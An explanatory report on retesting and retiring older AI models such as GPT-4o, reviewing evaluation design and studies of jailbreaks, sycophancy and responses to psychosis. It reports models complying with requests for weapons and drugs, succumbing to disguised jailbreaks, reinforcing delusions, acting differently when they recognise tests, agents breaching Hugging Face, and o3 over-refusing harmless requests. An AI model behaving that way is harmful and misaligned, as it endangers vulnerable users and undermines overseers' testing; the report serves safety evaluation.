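A developer has to keep checking that this is still true, because better tools can make an unchanged model more capable. A fallback model also receives an unusually large share of dangerous requests, so a test based on its ordinary users would underestimate how often people ask it for help with an attack. The developer should use the best available tools to test it on the kinds of requests that the newer model's classifiers flag.

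The older model also has to help honest people, since the classifiers flag many of their messages. A biologist the system moves from Fable 5 to Opus 5 still needs accurate answers. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to serious risk, and it lets Opus 5 answer biology questions with safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8.

After a switch in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back. Someone might trigger a switch by asking about viruses and later start talking about suicide. The model that is safest for questions about viruses could then be the wrong one for that conversation. A fallback model therefore needs up-to-date protections for people in distress, even if its developer chose it only for its limited skill in biology or hacking.

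Opus 4.8 also has to stay available. When it is overloaded or a customer has reached their usage limit, the API returns a refusal. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both rely on Opus 4.8 to handle flagged hacking requests, so Anthropic will have to find another model for those requests if it retires Opus 4.8.

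## Deciding when and how to test an older model again

Any older model that stays in service, including a fallback model such as Claude Opus 4.8, needs repeated testing. Its developer should decide in advance what would trigger a new test, how to run it, and how to respond to a bad result.

### What should trigger a new test

The simplest reason to test an older model again is that a new safety test has become available. Running the new test on a model released before the test existed is a retrospective evaluation. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's report on updated versions of two models, lists a benchmark called MentalHealthBench and further mental health tests with simulated, adversarial users. GPT-4o was still available in the API when OpenAI published the report in October, so the company could have run the same tests on GPT-4o.

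New tests often come from failures that nobody was looking for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned. Those tests could be just as useful for older models that do similar work.

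| Trigger | What to run first |
|---|---|
| A new safety test | The same test on every model still in service |
| A reported harm | The reported conversation, on the exact version involved |
| A new kind of attack | The attack on each older model, with its filters on |
| Better tools or prompting | The old capability tests, with the new tools |
| A change in who uses the model | Tests for the harms its remaining users are most exposed to |
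| A change to the product, such as better memory | Long conversations in the product itself |
| Six months without any of these | The usual automated tests |

A reported harm takes the most work to check. The developer can replay the conversation up to the harmful answer and have the model continue it 100 times. If 30 of the continuations contain a similar answer, the original was not a rare event. If none do, the developer should check whether the replay is missing something the original conversation had, such as a saved memory, before dismissing the report.

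Most of the other triggers don't need a new red team. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates automated tests from "deep dives" such as expert red teaming and laboratory studies. The same division would suit older models. A developer could run the automated tests at every trigger and bring in experts when the scores get worse, or when the harm is one that automated tests measure poorly.

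### Setting up the test

The tester should reach the model the same way its users do. A test of GPT-4o through the API in late 2025 would have left out ChatGPT's own instructions, memory and safety routing. The maker of a companion app that used the API, however, would have learned very little about the bare model from a test in ChatGPT.

It's best to run the test once with the safeguards on, to measure what users are likely to see, and once with them off, to measure what the model does on its own. Users get the model's unfiltered output when a filter misses something or an app doesn't have one. For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best scaffolds available, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. Outside testers usually can't switch off a developer's filters, so they should report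 which ones may have been running. Otherwise readers could credit the model with a refusal that came from a filter.

Testers also have to record which model answered. They should request a dated snapshot instead of an alias, and save the model name returned with each answer, along with the time, the instructions and the settings. For example, a scorecard from 0DIN, which Mozilla started in order to pay people who find flaws in AI models, lists 16 attack evaluations of GPT-4o from December 2025. It identifies the model only as "openai/gpt-4o", with no snapshot date, so a customer who has pinned the November 2024 snapshot can't tell whether the results apply to it.

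In ChatGPT, testers also had to allow for safety routing, since the name in the menu didn't always match the model that answered.

A small set of control questions can help the tester notice changes between rounds of testing. The tester asks the same ordinary questions many times in each round and compares the answers with those from earlier rounds. If a supposedly unchanged snapshot starts to answer very differently, the weights, filters or instructions have probably changed, and the tester should find out which before interpreting the safety scores. Similar answers make an accidental mix-up less likely, though they don't prove that the model is the same.

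### Giving old and new models the same test

A new model's score may not be comparable with the one in an older model's system card, because the two scores may come from different tests. In its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI said it had introduced harder tests because its models scored too well on the earlier ones for it to measure progress. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A safer model could therefore score lower on the new tests than its predecessor did on the easier ones.

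A test built this way can also make models that weren't used to design it look better than they are. If a developer picks 500 prompts because GPT-5.1 failed on them, GPT-5.1 will score very badly, while an older model with different weaknesses may score too well. The tester should add prompts that weren't chosen based on one model's mistakes.

A model's test results can also change because the grader has changed. OpenAI uses software to score most answers, and according to its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), one of its main measures is whether an answer is unsafe under the company's policies and its Model Spec. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and acknowledged that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new version, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An answer that passed under the old version could fail under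 the new one. Suppose a grader fails 20 of 1,000 saved answers and its replacement fails 50 of them. The model's failure rate would seem to have risen from 2% to 5%, even though the answers are the same. A developer that saves old answers can regrade them with the new grader to see how much of a change in the failure rate comes from the grader.

The cleanest way to compare the older and newer models is to run both on the same prompts in the same week, with the same grader. OpenAI appears to do something close to this for some models. In the preview of its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI noted that the comparison scores came from recent snapshots of earlier models and might differ slightly from those in previous cards. But customers may have pinned a different snapshot from the one tested.

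Real conversations are harder to compare, because the people who stay with an old model differ from those who leave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company avoids this problem by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. This holds the user, the topic and the earlier answers constant. Keeping the earlier answers is a weakness when the suspected fault builds up slowly. If GPT-5 wrote the first 50 replies, the test can't show how the conversation would have gone with GPT-4o from the start. For a fault like sycophancy, the tester also needs conversations in which each model writes every reply to a simulated user or a volunteer.

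OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse in it. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they would be graded obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A small gap between an old and a new model could therefore come partly from the newer one's skill at spotting tests, and it is hard to predict which model this favours.

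### What a clean result can show

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

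This limit applies only to the kind of prompts in the test, and only if the trials are independent. If the tester wrote ten prompts and made 30 slightly reworded copies of each, the results may provide little more evidence than ten trials would. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

Serious harms can be far rarer than 1%. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model answered one in five of these badly, it would fail once in every 50,000 messages. More than 99% of random samples of 300 messages would contain no such failure. To show that the rate was below one in 50,000, the tester would need about 150,000 trials without a failure.

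Testing the rare situation directly is much more efficient. With 300 messages that all show signs of psychosis, the same model would fail about 60 times. If a better model failed on none of them, its failure rate in this situation would probably be below 1%, or less than one failure in a million messages overall. A product that handled 100 million messages a day could still produce up to 100 of these failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test messages resemble what distressed people write. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, noting that not seeing failures does not establish reliability across settings.

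OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures too rare to turn up in ordinary traffic. The agents change the task, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. This works well for discovering that an old model can fail in a certain way, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model does. If an agent finds one failure in 10,000 attempts, users might encounter that failure much more or much less often, because the agent chose its attempts to make the model fail.

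Testers should also interpret small differences between models carefully. If the older model fails three trials in 300 and the newer one fails none, the newer one may look safer only by chance. Even if both were equally likely to fail, all three failures would come from the same model about a quarter of the time. This evidence alone isn't enough to tell customers to switch, so the tester should run more trials first.

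### Acting on the result

A developer should decide what counts as a bad result before it runs the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away a failure in a model that customers like. OpenAI already sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance.

| Result | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The older model does about as well as its successor | Keep it in service and publish the date of the test |
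| It fails more often, but filters catch the failures | Check that every route to the model has those filters |
| It fails more often and users see the failures | Add a filter or routing, stop taking new customers and test again by a fixed date |
| It does serious harm in situations that users really meet | Restrict or suspend the affected use at once and bring the closing date forward |
| The successor does worse | Fix the successor before moving people to it for safety reasons |

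The last case does happen. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog review of a system card from November 2026, OpenAI saw the two new models become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

Permanent fixes take time, so the developer also needs a stopgap. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sensibly required the company to promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime if it couldn't put a required safeguard in place immediately. For an older model, the stopgap might be a stricter filter, a lower usage limit or a temporary switch to another model for one kind of request.

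### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's promises mostly concern models that are new or changing. Its Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. It can also apply to an existing model when the conditions of its use change significantly, for example because OpenAI releases the weights or adds a major feature. OpenAI says it follows improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with models, and reassesses its tests as needed. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

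OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and EU rules, comes closer to a schedule. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its safety reports on its "most capable frontier models". It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
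- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.
- OpenAI considers the model similarly safe or safer, under criteria in the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

A legacy model could easily go without retesting, because it may no longer be among the most capable and, if its weights haven't changed, OpenAI can say that its capabilities haven't either. Yet OpenAI writes in the same document that it treats a single capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may later bring out more of a model's capabilities. OpenAI doesn't say whether the six-month review accounts for such gains.

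Under the framework, OpenAI also reassesses a model if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects the risk has changed. This wording allows lighter tests of older models but doesn't require them.

When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might stop being valid. It could turn this record into a firmer rule by publishing the list for each older model and promising to test the model again whenever one of the conditions is met.

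OpenAI's newer procedures focus on the period before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to the public. OpenAI also monitors frontier models in most settings after release. But a public model has no further stage to enter, so it gets no further review of this kind.

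In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, whatever their age. For each model, the report must give the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards in place and discuss how well they work. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

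This is the better rule for legacy models because it keeps them in the report by default until Anthropic withdraws them. However, Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, and it doesn't promise to rerun every test for each report. A Risk Report from late 2026 could therefore rely on a test from 2025, so readers should check the test dates.

OpenAI's governance framework addresses severe risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and handles other concerns elsewhere. Neither policy is aimed at the harms for which GPT-4o became known. The firmest promises to reassess models therefore cover the dangers where less capable older models usually matter least.

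The EU's AI Act won't fill this gap soon. As adopted in 2024, it gave developers until 2 August 2027 to comply with its duties for general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Those duties include adversarial testing for the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o's last text snapshots in its API more than six months before the 2027 deadline. GPT-5 came out five days after the 2025 cut-off, so it didn't get the extra time.

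### What OpenAI has published about older models

OpenAI created its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 partly to deal with ageing test results. It said the hub would let it share results "on an ongoing basis", not only when a model launches. The hub covered forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors and whether a model follows the right instructions when several conflict. OpenAI promised to update it "periodically" but set no interval. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* pointed out that OpenAI ran the tests itself and chose which results to show.

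An unofficial copy of the hub from February 2026 still gave 14 May 2025 as the date of the last update. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had neglected the hub, since the copy may have been older than the live page. By November 2026, OpenAI also had a site called the Deployment Safety Hub. On its front page, *Deployment safety*, OpenAI says it shares how deployed models perform in tests. The eight updates listed there all covered new or updated models and tools, and no title mentioned a new test of an older model.

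Older models appear in system cards as points of comparison, but they soon drop out. In August 2025, OpenAI presented the main chat version of GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4o. The GPT-5.2 card compares results on the harder safety tests with those of GPT-5.1, although ChatGPT's subscribers could still choose GPT-4o when GPT-5.2 came out. A year later, the passages of the GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quotes compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra. Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor helps someone deciding whether to upgrade, but not a customer who is three versions behind.

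OpenAI's new outside assessors are unlikely to focus on older models at first. In November 2026, the company signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for example, will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models in training and internal use. That is a reasonable priority after the Hugging Face break-in, but it leaves the testing of legacy models to others.

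Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, could cover some older models cheaply. Anthropic lists bounties among the protections it will maintain against chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't specify there which models are eligible. 0DIN tested GPT-4o four months after OpenAI first replaced it, and the titles of those tests describe them as attacks on multiple models. Once someone has written an attack, trying it on one more model takes little effort. A developer could encourage this by listing each eligible model in its bounty rules until it shuts that model down.

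OpenAI may still be testing its older models, and may well have results for GPT-4o that it hasn't published. In 2025, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, clinicians compared the two models for the company, and OpenAI says it tracks its tests for known failures across generations of models. But without published results, a hospital or an app maker can't tell an untested model from one that passed last month. OpenAI could fix this by adding the snapshot it last tested, the test date and the names of the tests to each entry in its public list of models.

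## What tests of GPT-4o and its successors found

In June and early July 2025, while GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model, Anthropic tested it alongside three other OpenAI models. OpenAI tested two Claude models in return. The companies published their results on 27 August, 15 days after OpenAI put GPT-4o back in ChatGPT's model menu for all paying users.

### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

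*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

A version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests played the user. It started from 250 prompts, invented a situation for each conversation and could also write the system prompt. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model it was judging.

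Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the API, and OpenAI relaxed some filters that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore show how the models behaved with fewer protections than ChatGPT users had.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when the system prompt encouraged them to. In the tests, models helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials, make methamphetamine and bombs, and plan terrorist attacks. Some requests took several attempts or a flimsy excuse, but in most cases asking was enough. The reasoning model o3 resisted much better, but it also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios.

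In a second experiment, Anthropic told another Claude model to look for bad behaviour in any way it liked and ran it 50 times against each model. This time o3 did no better than the Claude models. GPT-4o outlined how to make illegal drugs for someone who claimed to be doing pharmacology research.

The misuse findings matter most for GPT-4o in the API, where a malicious customer can write a system prompt that encourages harmful answers. OpenAI then has to rely on its filters and account checks.

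Bowman and colleagues found some problems with sycophancy in every model except o3. They also saw models from both companies endorse what seemed to be delusions. The models usually pushed back at first and suggested getting help, but became encouraging after the simulated user had ignored them for a few turns. Even o3, under a system prompt to emphasise empathy, once accepted a simulated cancer patient's growing belief that their oncologist was poisoning them as part of a conspiracy.

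Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did worst on delusions, which is surprising given GPT-4o's reputation. This may be because Anthropic tested a different version of GPT-4o from the one in ChatGPT. If Anthropic used the alias "gpt-4o", it tested the August 2024 snapshot, which lacked the 2025 updates that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

The scores also depended heavily on the 250 starting prompts, so Bowman and colleagues treat only clear differences between models as meaningful. A Claude model may also be biased when judging Claude's competitors. But OpenAI found a similar weakness when it tested the models for jailbreaks.

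OpenAI (2025) took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or encoding the text. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more often than the reasoning models. The simple trick of asking how people had done something harmful in the past worked consistently on both. OpenAI's staff read many of the answers and found that the automatic grader had made many mistakes, but the weakness of these two models was still "extremely clear".

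OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, released after the tests, was substantially better at resisting misuse and avoiding sycophancy. Paying users who had gone back to GPT-4o didn't get these improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged results before publishing them, but they don't say whether OpenAI had Anthropic's findings when it decided to restore GPT-4o.

### What clinicians thought of GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5

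After updating GPT-5 on 3 October, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare its answers with those of earlier models, including GPT-4o. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations and judged whether each was desirable.

| Subject | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Number reported (n) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other serious mental health problems | 39% | 677 |
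| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 |

OpenAI's most direct published comparison of GPT-4o with a successor on the harms GPT-4o became known for found that the newer model, GPT-5, did better in every category. But OpenAI gives only the relative reductions, so readers can't work out how often either model failed. If clinicians disliked 10 of every 100 mental health answers from GPT-4o, a 39% reduction would leave about 6 from GPT-5. If they disliked 80, it would leave about 49.

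The missing failure rates also make it hard to judge whether chance could explain the differences. The three numbers in the last column add up to 1,814, so they probably count the answers from all the models together. If half of the 677 mental health answers came from GPT-4o and half from GPT-5, and GPT-4o's failure rate was 10%, clinicians would have disliked about 34 of its answers and 21 of GPT-5's. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. If GPT-4o's failure rate was 80%, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

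Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair agreement, but this figure too depends on the failure rate. Two people who each marked a random 15% of answers as undesirable would agree about 75% of the time.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer, or whether any of them had also written ideal answers for the company. An outside team could check the comparison if OpenAI published the failure rates and a sample of the rated answers.

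### How the first GPT-5 scored

The clinicians compared GPT-4o with the October update of GPT-5, not the version that had replaced GPT-4o in August. OpenAI wrote two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, and ran them retrospectively on the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant. Software graded whether each answer broke OpenAI's policies.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
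|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The percentages show how many answers passed. OpenAI's blog post rounds the first two October scores down to 92% and 97%.

Because OpenAI chose hard cases, a score of 27% doesn't mean that GPT-5 gave bad answers to 73% of people with signs of psychosis. Suppose a model fails in 100 of 10,000 conversations. If a tester builds a test from those 100 and 37 that went well, the model will score 27%, even though it failed in only 1% of the original conversations.

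The scores show that the August version of GPT-5 had serious weaknesses that further training could fix. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with that version before it had these tests. For about eight weeks, anyone who left GPT-4o for safety reasons moved to a default model with large faults in the same area. This weakens any claim that keeping people on the August version would have been clearly safer, though it doesn't justify restoring GPT-4o without checks.

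OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's scores on these two tests, and they can't be calculated from the clinicians' ratings, because software graded the tests and may have counted different responses as failures. The October version failed 7.4% of the mental health test. If the standards did match and this were 39% less than GPT-4o's failure rate, GPT-4o would have failed about 12% and passed 88%, far better than the August GPT-5. OpenAI could find GPT-4o's actual score by running the same test on it.

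The update made a few things slightly worse. Besides the small drop on extremism, the rate of made-up answers on a test of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. Both changes seem minor compared with the gains on mental health, but the rise in made-up answers might matter more to a customer who uses the model to look up facts.

The October scores probably make the new version look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model what a good answer was and to track its progress. Psychologists from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK later tested the free version of ChatGPT-5 by role-playing people with mental health problems, and found that it still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice, according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025).

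### Single messages with signs of psychosis

An independent team tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 side by side in ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025. JAMA Psychiatry, a peer-reviewed journal, published the study, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, in March 2026. OpenAI hadn't yet announced safety routing when the tests took place, so the answers attributed to GPT-4o very probably came from that model.

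The researchers wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send. The study's public dataset divides them into five kinds: unusual or delusional ideas, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. Each message had a control of similar length and structure but without signs of psychosis. The team sent all 158 to GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT. Clinicians who didn't know which version had answered rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

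The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of a bad answer are the number of bad answers divided by the number of good ones, and the ratio compares the odds for psychotic messages with the odds for controls. A ratio of 1 would mean signs of psychosis made no difference.

| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto | 9.08 | 4.24 to 21.02 |
| GPT-4o | 14.15 | 6.12 to 37.23 |
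| Free version | 43.37 | 18.44 to 112.80 |

All three versions did much worse on psychotic messages. GPT-5 Auto had a lower ratio than GPT-4o, but the intervals overlap so much that the study can't establish which was better. GPT-5 Auto did better than the free version, which most people use.

These odds ratios compare each model's answers to psychotic messages with its answers to controls, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a higher failure rate. For example, if one model answered 10% of the controls badly and another only 2%, ratios of 9.08 and 14.15 would mean they answered about 50% and 22% of the psychotic messages badly. The second model would then be safer for someone with psychosis, despite its higher ratio.

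PsyPost made a similar mistake in its news headline, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The figure is another of the study's odds ratios, 25.84, presented as a ratio of probabilities. If the free version answered 5% of the controls badly, that odds ratio would mean it answered about 58% of the psychotic messages badly, just under 12 times the rate.

The design also leaves out long conversations, because each test was a single message. People worried most about GPT-4o in long conversations, and most accounts of chatbots strengthening someone's delusions involve them.

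### A test in which GPT-4o did better

Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse to each of GPT-4o and GPT-5. CCDH found GPT-5 more dangerous, judging 53% of its answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5 also encouraged users to keep talking 99% of the time.

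CCDH blamed OpenAI's switch from refusals to safe-completions, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The newer training could well produce more answers that CCDH would count as harmful, because a partial answer contains information that a refusal doesn't. Whether that information would hurt anyone depends on the answer, since general facts about a drug's risks are less likely to do harm than advice on hiding its use.

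The models differed by about a dozen answers. If each answer were an independent trial, two equally safe models would differ by this much roughly one time in seven. CCDH used the same prompts for both, so comparing the answers prompt by prompt might give a clearer result.

An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is another reason for caution. Its August 2025 report, *Fake friend*, found that 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT answers (53%) on similar subjects were harmful. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, also by CCDH, identifies the model tested as ChatGPT-4o. So GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers was 53% in that test and 43% in the next. The tests used different sets of prompts, but this difference is as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the later test.

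The finding still deserves attention. CCDH published it 11 days after OpenAI updated GPT-5, so it most likely describes the August version, which failed almost a fifth of OpenAI's own hard cases about self-harm instructions. Landymore's headline in Futurism, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, is too broad. The finding suggests that the August version may have been worse at withholding certain dangerous details, and that a developer should test a model's successor for this before moving vulnerable users to it.

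Another peer-reviewed comparison favours the newer generation. *Between Help and Harm* tested five models on messages that suggested a mental health crisis, used another language model to judge the answers, and found GPT-5 nano significantly safer than GPT-4o mini. Both are small, cheap models, so the result may not apply to the full-size versions, but it is relevant to owners of websites whose plugins still run on GPT-4o mini.

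### Long conversations

Two studies from 2026 tested how models behave over longer conversations. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* gave five models an escalating conversation with a user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, the researchers tested each model at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. People then rated the answers for risk and safety.

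GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro had high risk scores and low safety scores, while GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 had the reverse. The gap tended to grow as conversations got longer. The three riskier models generally got worse as delusional material built up, while the other two responded to it by intervening more strongly. A short test could therefore badly underestimate the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

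For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The fictional user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He began with mild odd experiences and gradually developed psychotic beliefs, some about the AI itself. Four psychology students rated every answer, including on whether the model treated the conversation as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when a model told the user to limit or stop talking to chatbots.

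| Model | First treated it as a clinical problem | Did so consistently from | First advised stepping away | Days with that advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | Day 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | Never | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | Never | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Day 22 | Day 27 | Day 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never | Never | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 7 | 23 |
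| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 3 | 28 |

GPT-5.1 Instant first detected the problem 15 days before GPT-4o did, which could matter a lot because early treatment can prevent some people from developing full psychosis. But it began detecting the problem consistently only four days before GPT-4o. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever suggested a break from the chatbot, and both tended to present themselves as the user's helper. The raters scored GPT-5.1 higher than GPT-4o for this kind of emotional support, though their agreement on that measure was poor. Comfort from the AI may contribute to the problem when a user's delusions involve the AI.

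Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating the user as ill too soon, on day 3, when he had reported only mild experiences. A real person might have stopped confiding in anyone after such an answer.

In the study, a newer model also did worse than an older one from the same company. Claude Haiku 3.5 eventually recognised the danger, but the later and larger Claude Sonnet 4 never did, so a higher version number did not mean better protection in this case.

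These dates come from one conversation with each model, and models give different answers each time. A second run might have moved GPT-4o's day 22 a week earlier or later. The script was also fixed, so the user sent the same next message whatever the model had told him. In real life, good advice on day 7 might have changed what happened on day 8.

The choice of simulated user can also change how models rank. *AI Induced Psychosis*, a 2025 investigation by Tim Hua, found that Claude Sonnet 4 handled his simulated users quite well, but the model did badly on Spiral-Bench, where the simulated user is an overeager seeker who drifts into delusion. GPT-4o did poorly in both 2026 studies, which used different stories and scoring, so its weakness in long conversations is unlikely to come from one particular script.

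Testing through the API also makes the results a less reliable guide to what ChatGPT's users experienced. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test chatbots through the apps and websites that people actually use.

### Evidence from patients

Tests with simulated users can't show whether a model made a real person ill. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* studied this question using the health records of a large US medical provider. Chatbot conversations that worsened psychosis were most common among patients having their first episode.

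Many of the cases came after GPT-4o's release, which fits the model's record of sycophancy. But the study can't show that GPT-4o caused them, because ChatGPT also gained a huge number of users in those years, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer after news coverage of such cases.

The paper calls for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. Because of safety routing, those logs would also have to identify which model wrote each answer.

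## Retiring an older model

GPT-4o's poor results in long conversations gave OpenAI a reason to move people to newer models. But some of the people most at risk from GPT-4o were probably also the most attached to it, so removing it could hurt them too. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before removing the model in February 2026. That October, it gave API customers three months' notice.

### How much notice to give

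A shorter notice period ends exposure to a faulty model sooner but gives users and developers less time to switch. Suppose a model seriously harms ten of its users each month. About five more people would be harmed before the shutdown with two weeks' notice, compared with 30 with three months' notice. The shorter period is better unless losing the model suddenly harms at least 25 more people than losing it gradually would. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for GPT-4o.

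A developer can make a long notice period safer by closing the model to new users and adding filters on the day of the announcement. If those steps halved the harm in this example, a three-month notice period would harm 15 people instead of 30.

OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for models in general release. The minimum is three months for image generators and for specialised variants, such as a version tuned for chat or coding. Previews may get much less, such as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it, but doesn't define which concerns would count. In June 2026, OpenAI also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but it had removed that sentence by November.

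On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o's last two text snapshots in the API on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of the six-month minimum. Digital Matters pointed out the shortfall and that OpenAI's entry gave no reason for it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

OpenAI's entry doesn't cite the safety exception either. It also covers GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so the short notice doesn't imply a judgement on GPT-4o's behaviour. OpenAI had given six months' notice for GPT-4o's May 2024 snapshot. In an email to customers, quoted in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, it said it was shutting down that group of models to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. OpenAI also gave six months' notice for GPT-5.1, whose retirement it announced two weeks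 before GPT-4o's.

Three months may be enough to change a model's name in the code, but testing the replacement takes longer. Digital Matters warns that GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-4o, by default reasons before it answers. This can raise costs, slow replies and break older plugins that let the model trigger actions in other software. The last weeks of the notice period also fall over Christmas and New Year, when many companies have few programmers at work.

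### The removal from ChatGPT

Questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestream with Sam Altman in October 2025. He said that some users loved the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He also promised to keep it available to paying adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. OpenAI announced the model's removal about three months later.

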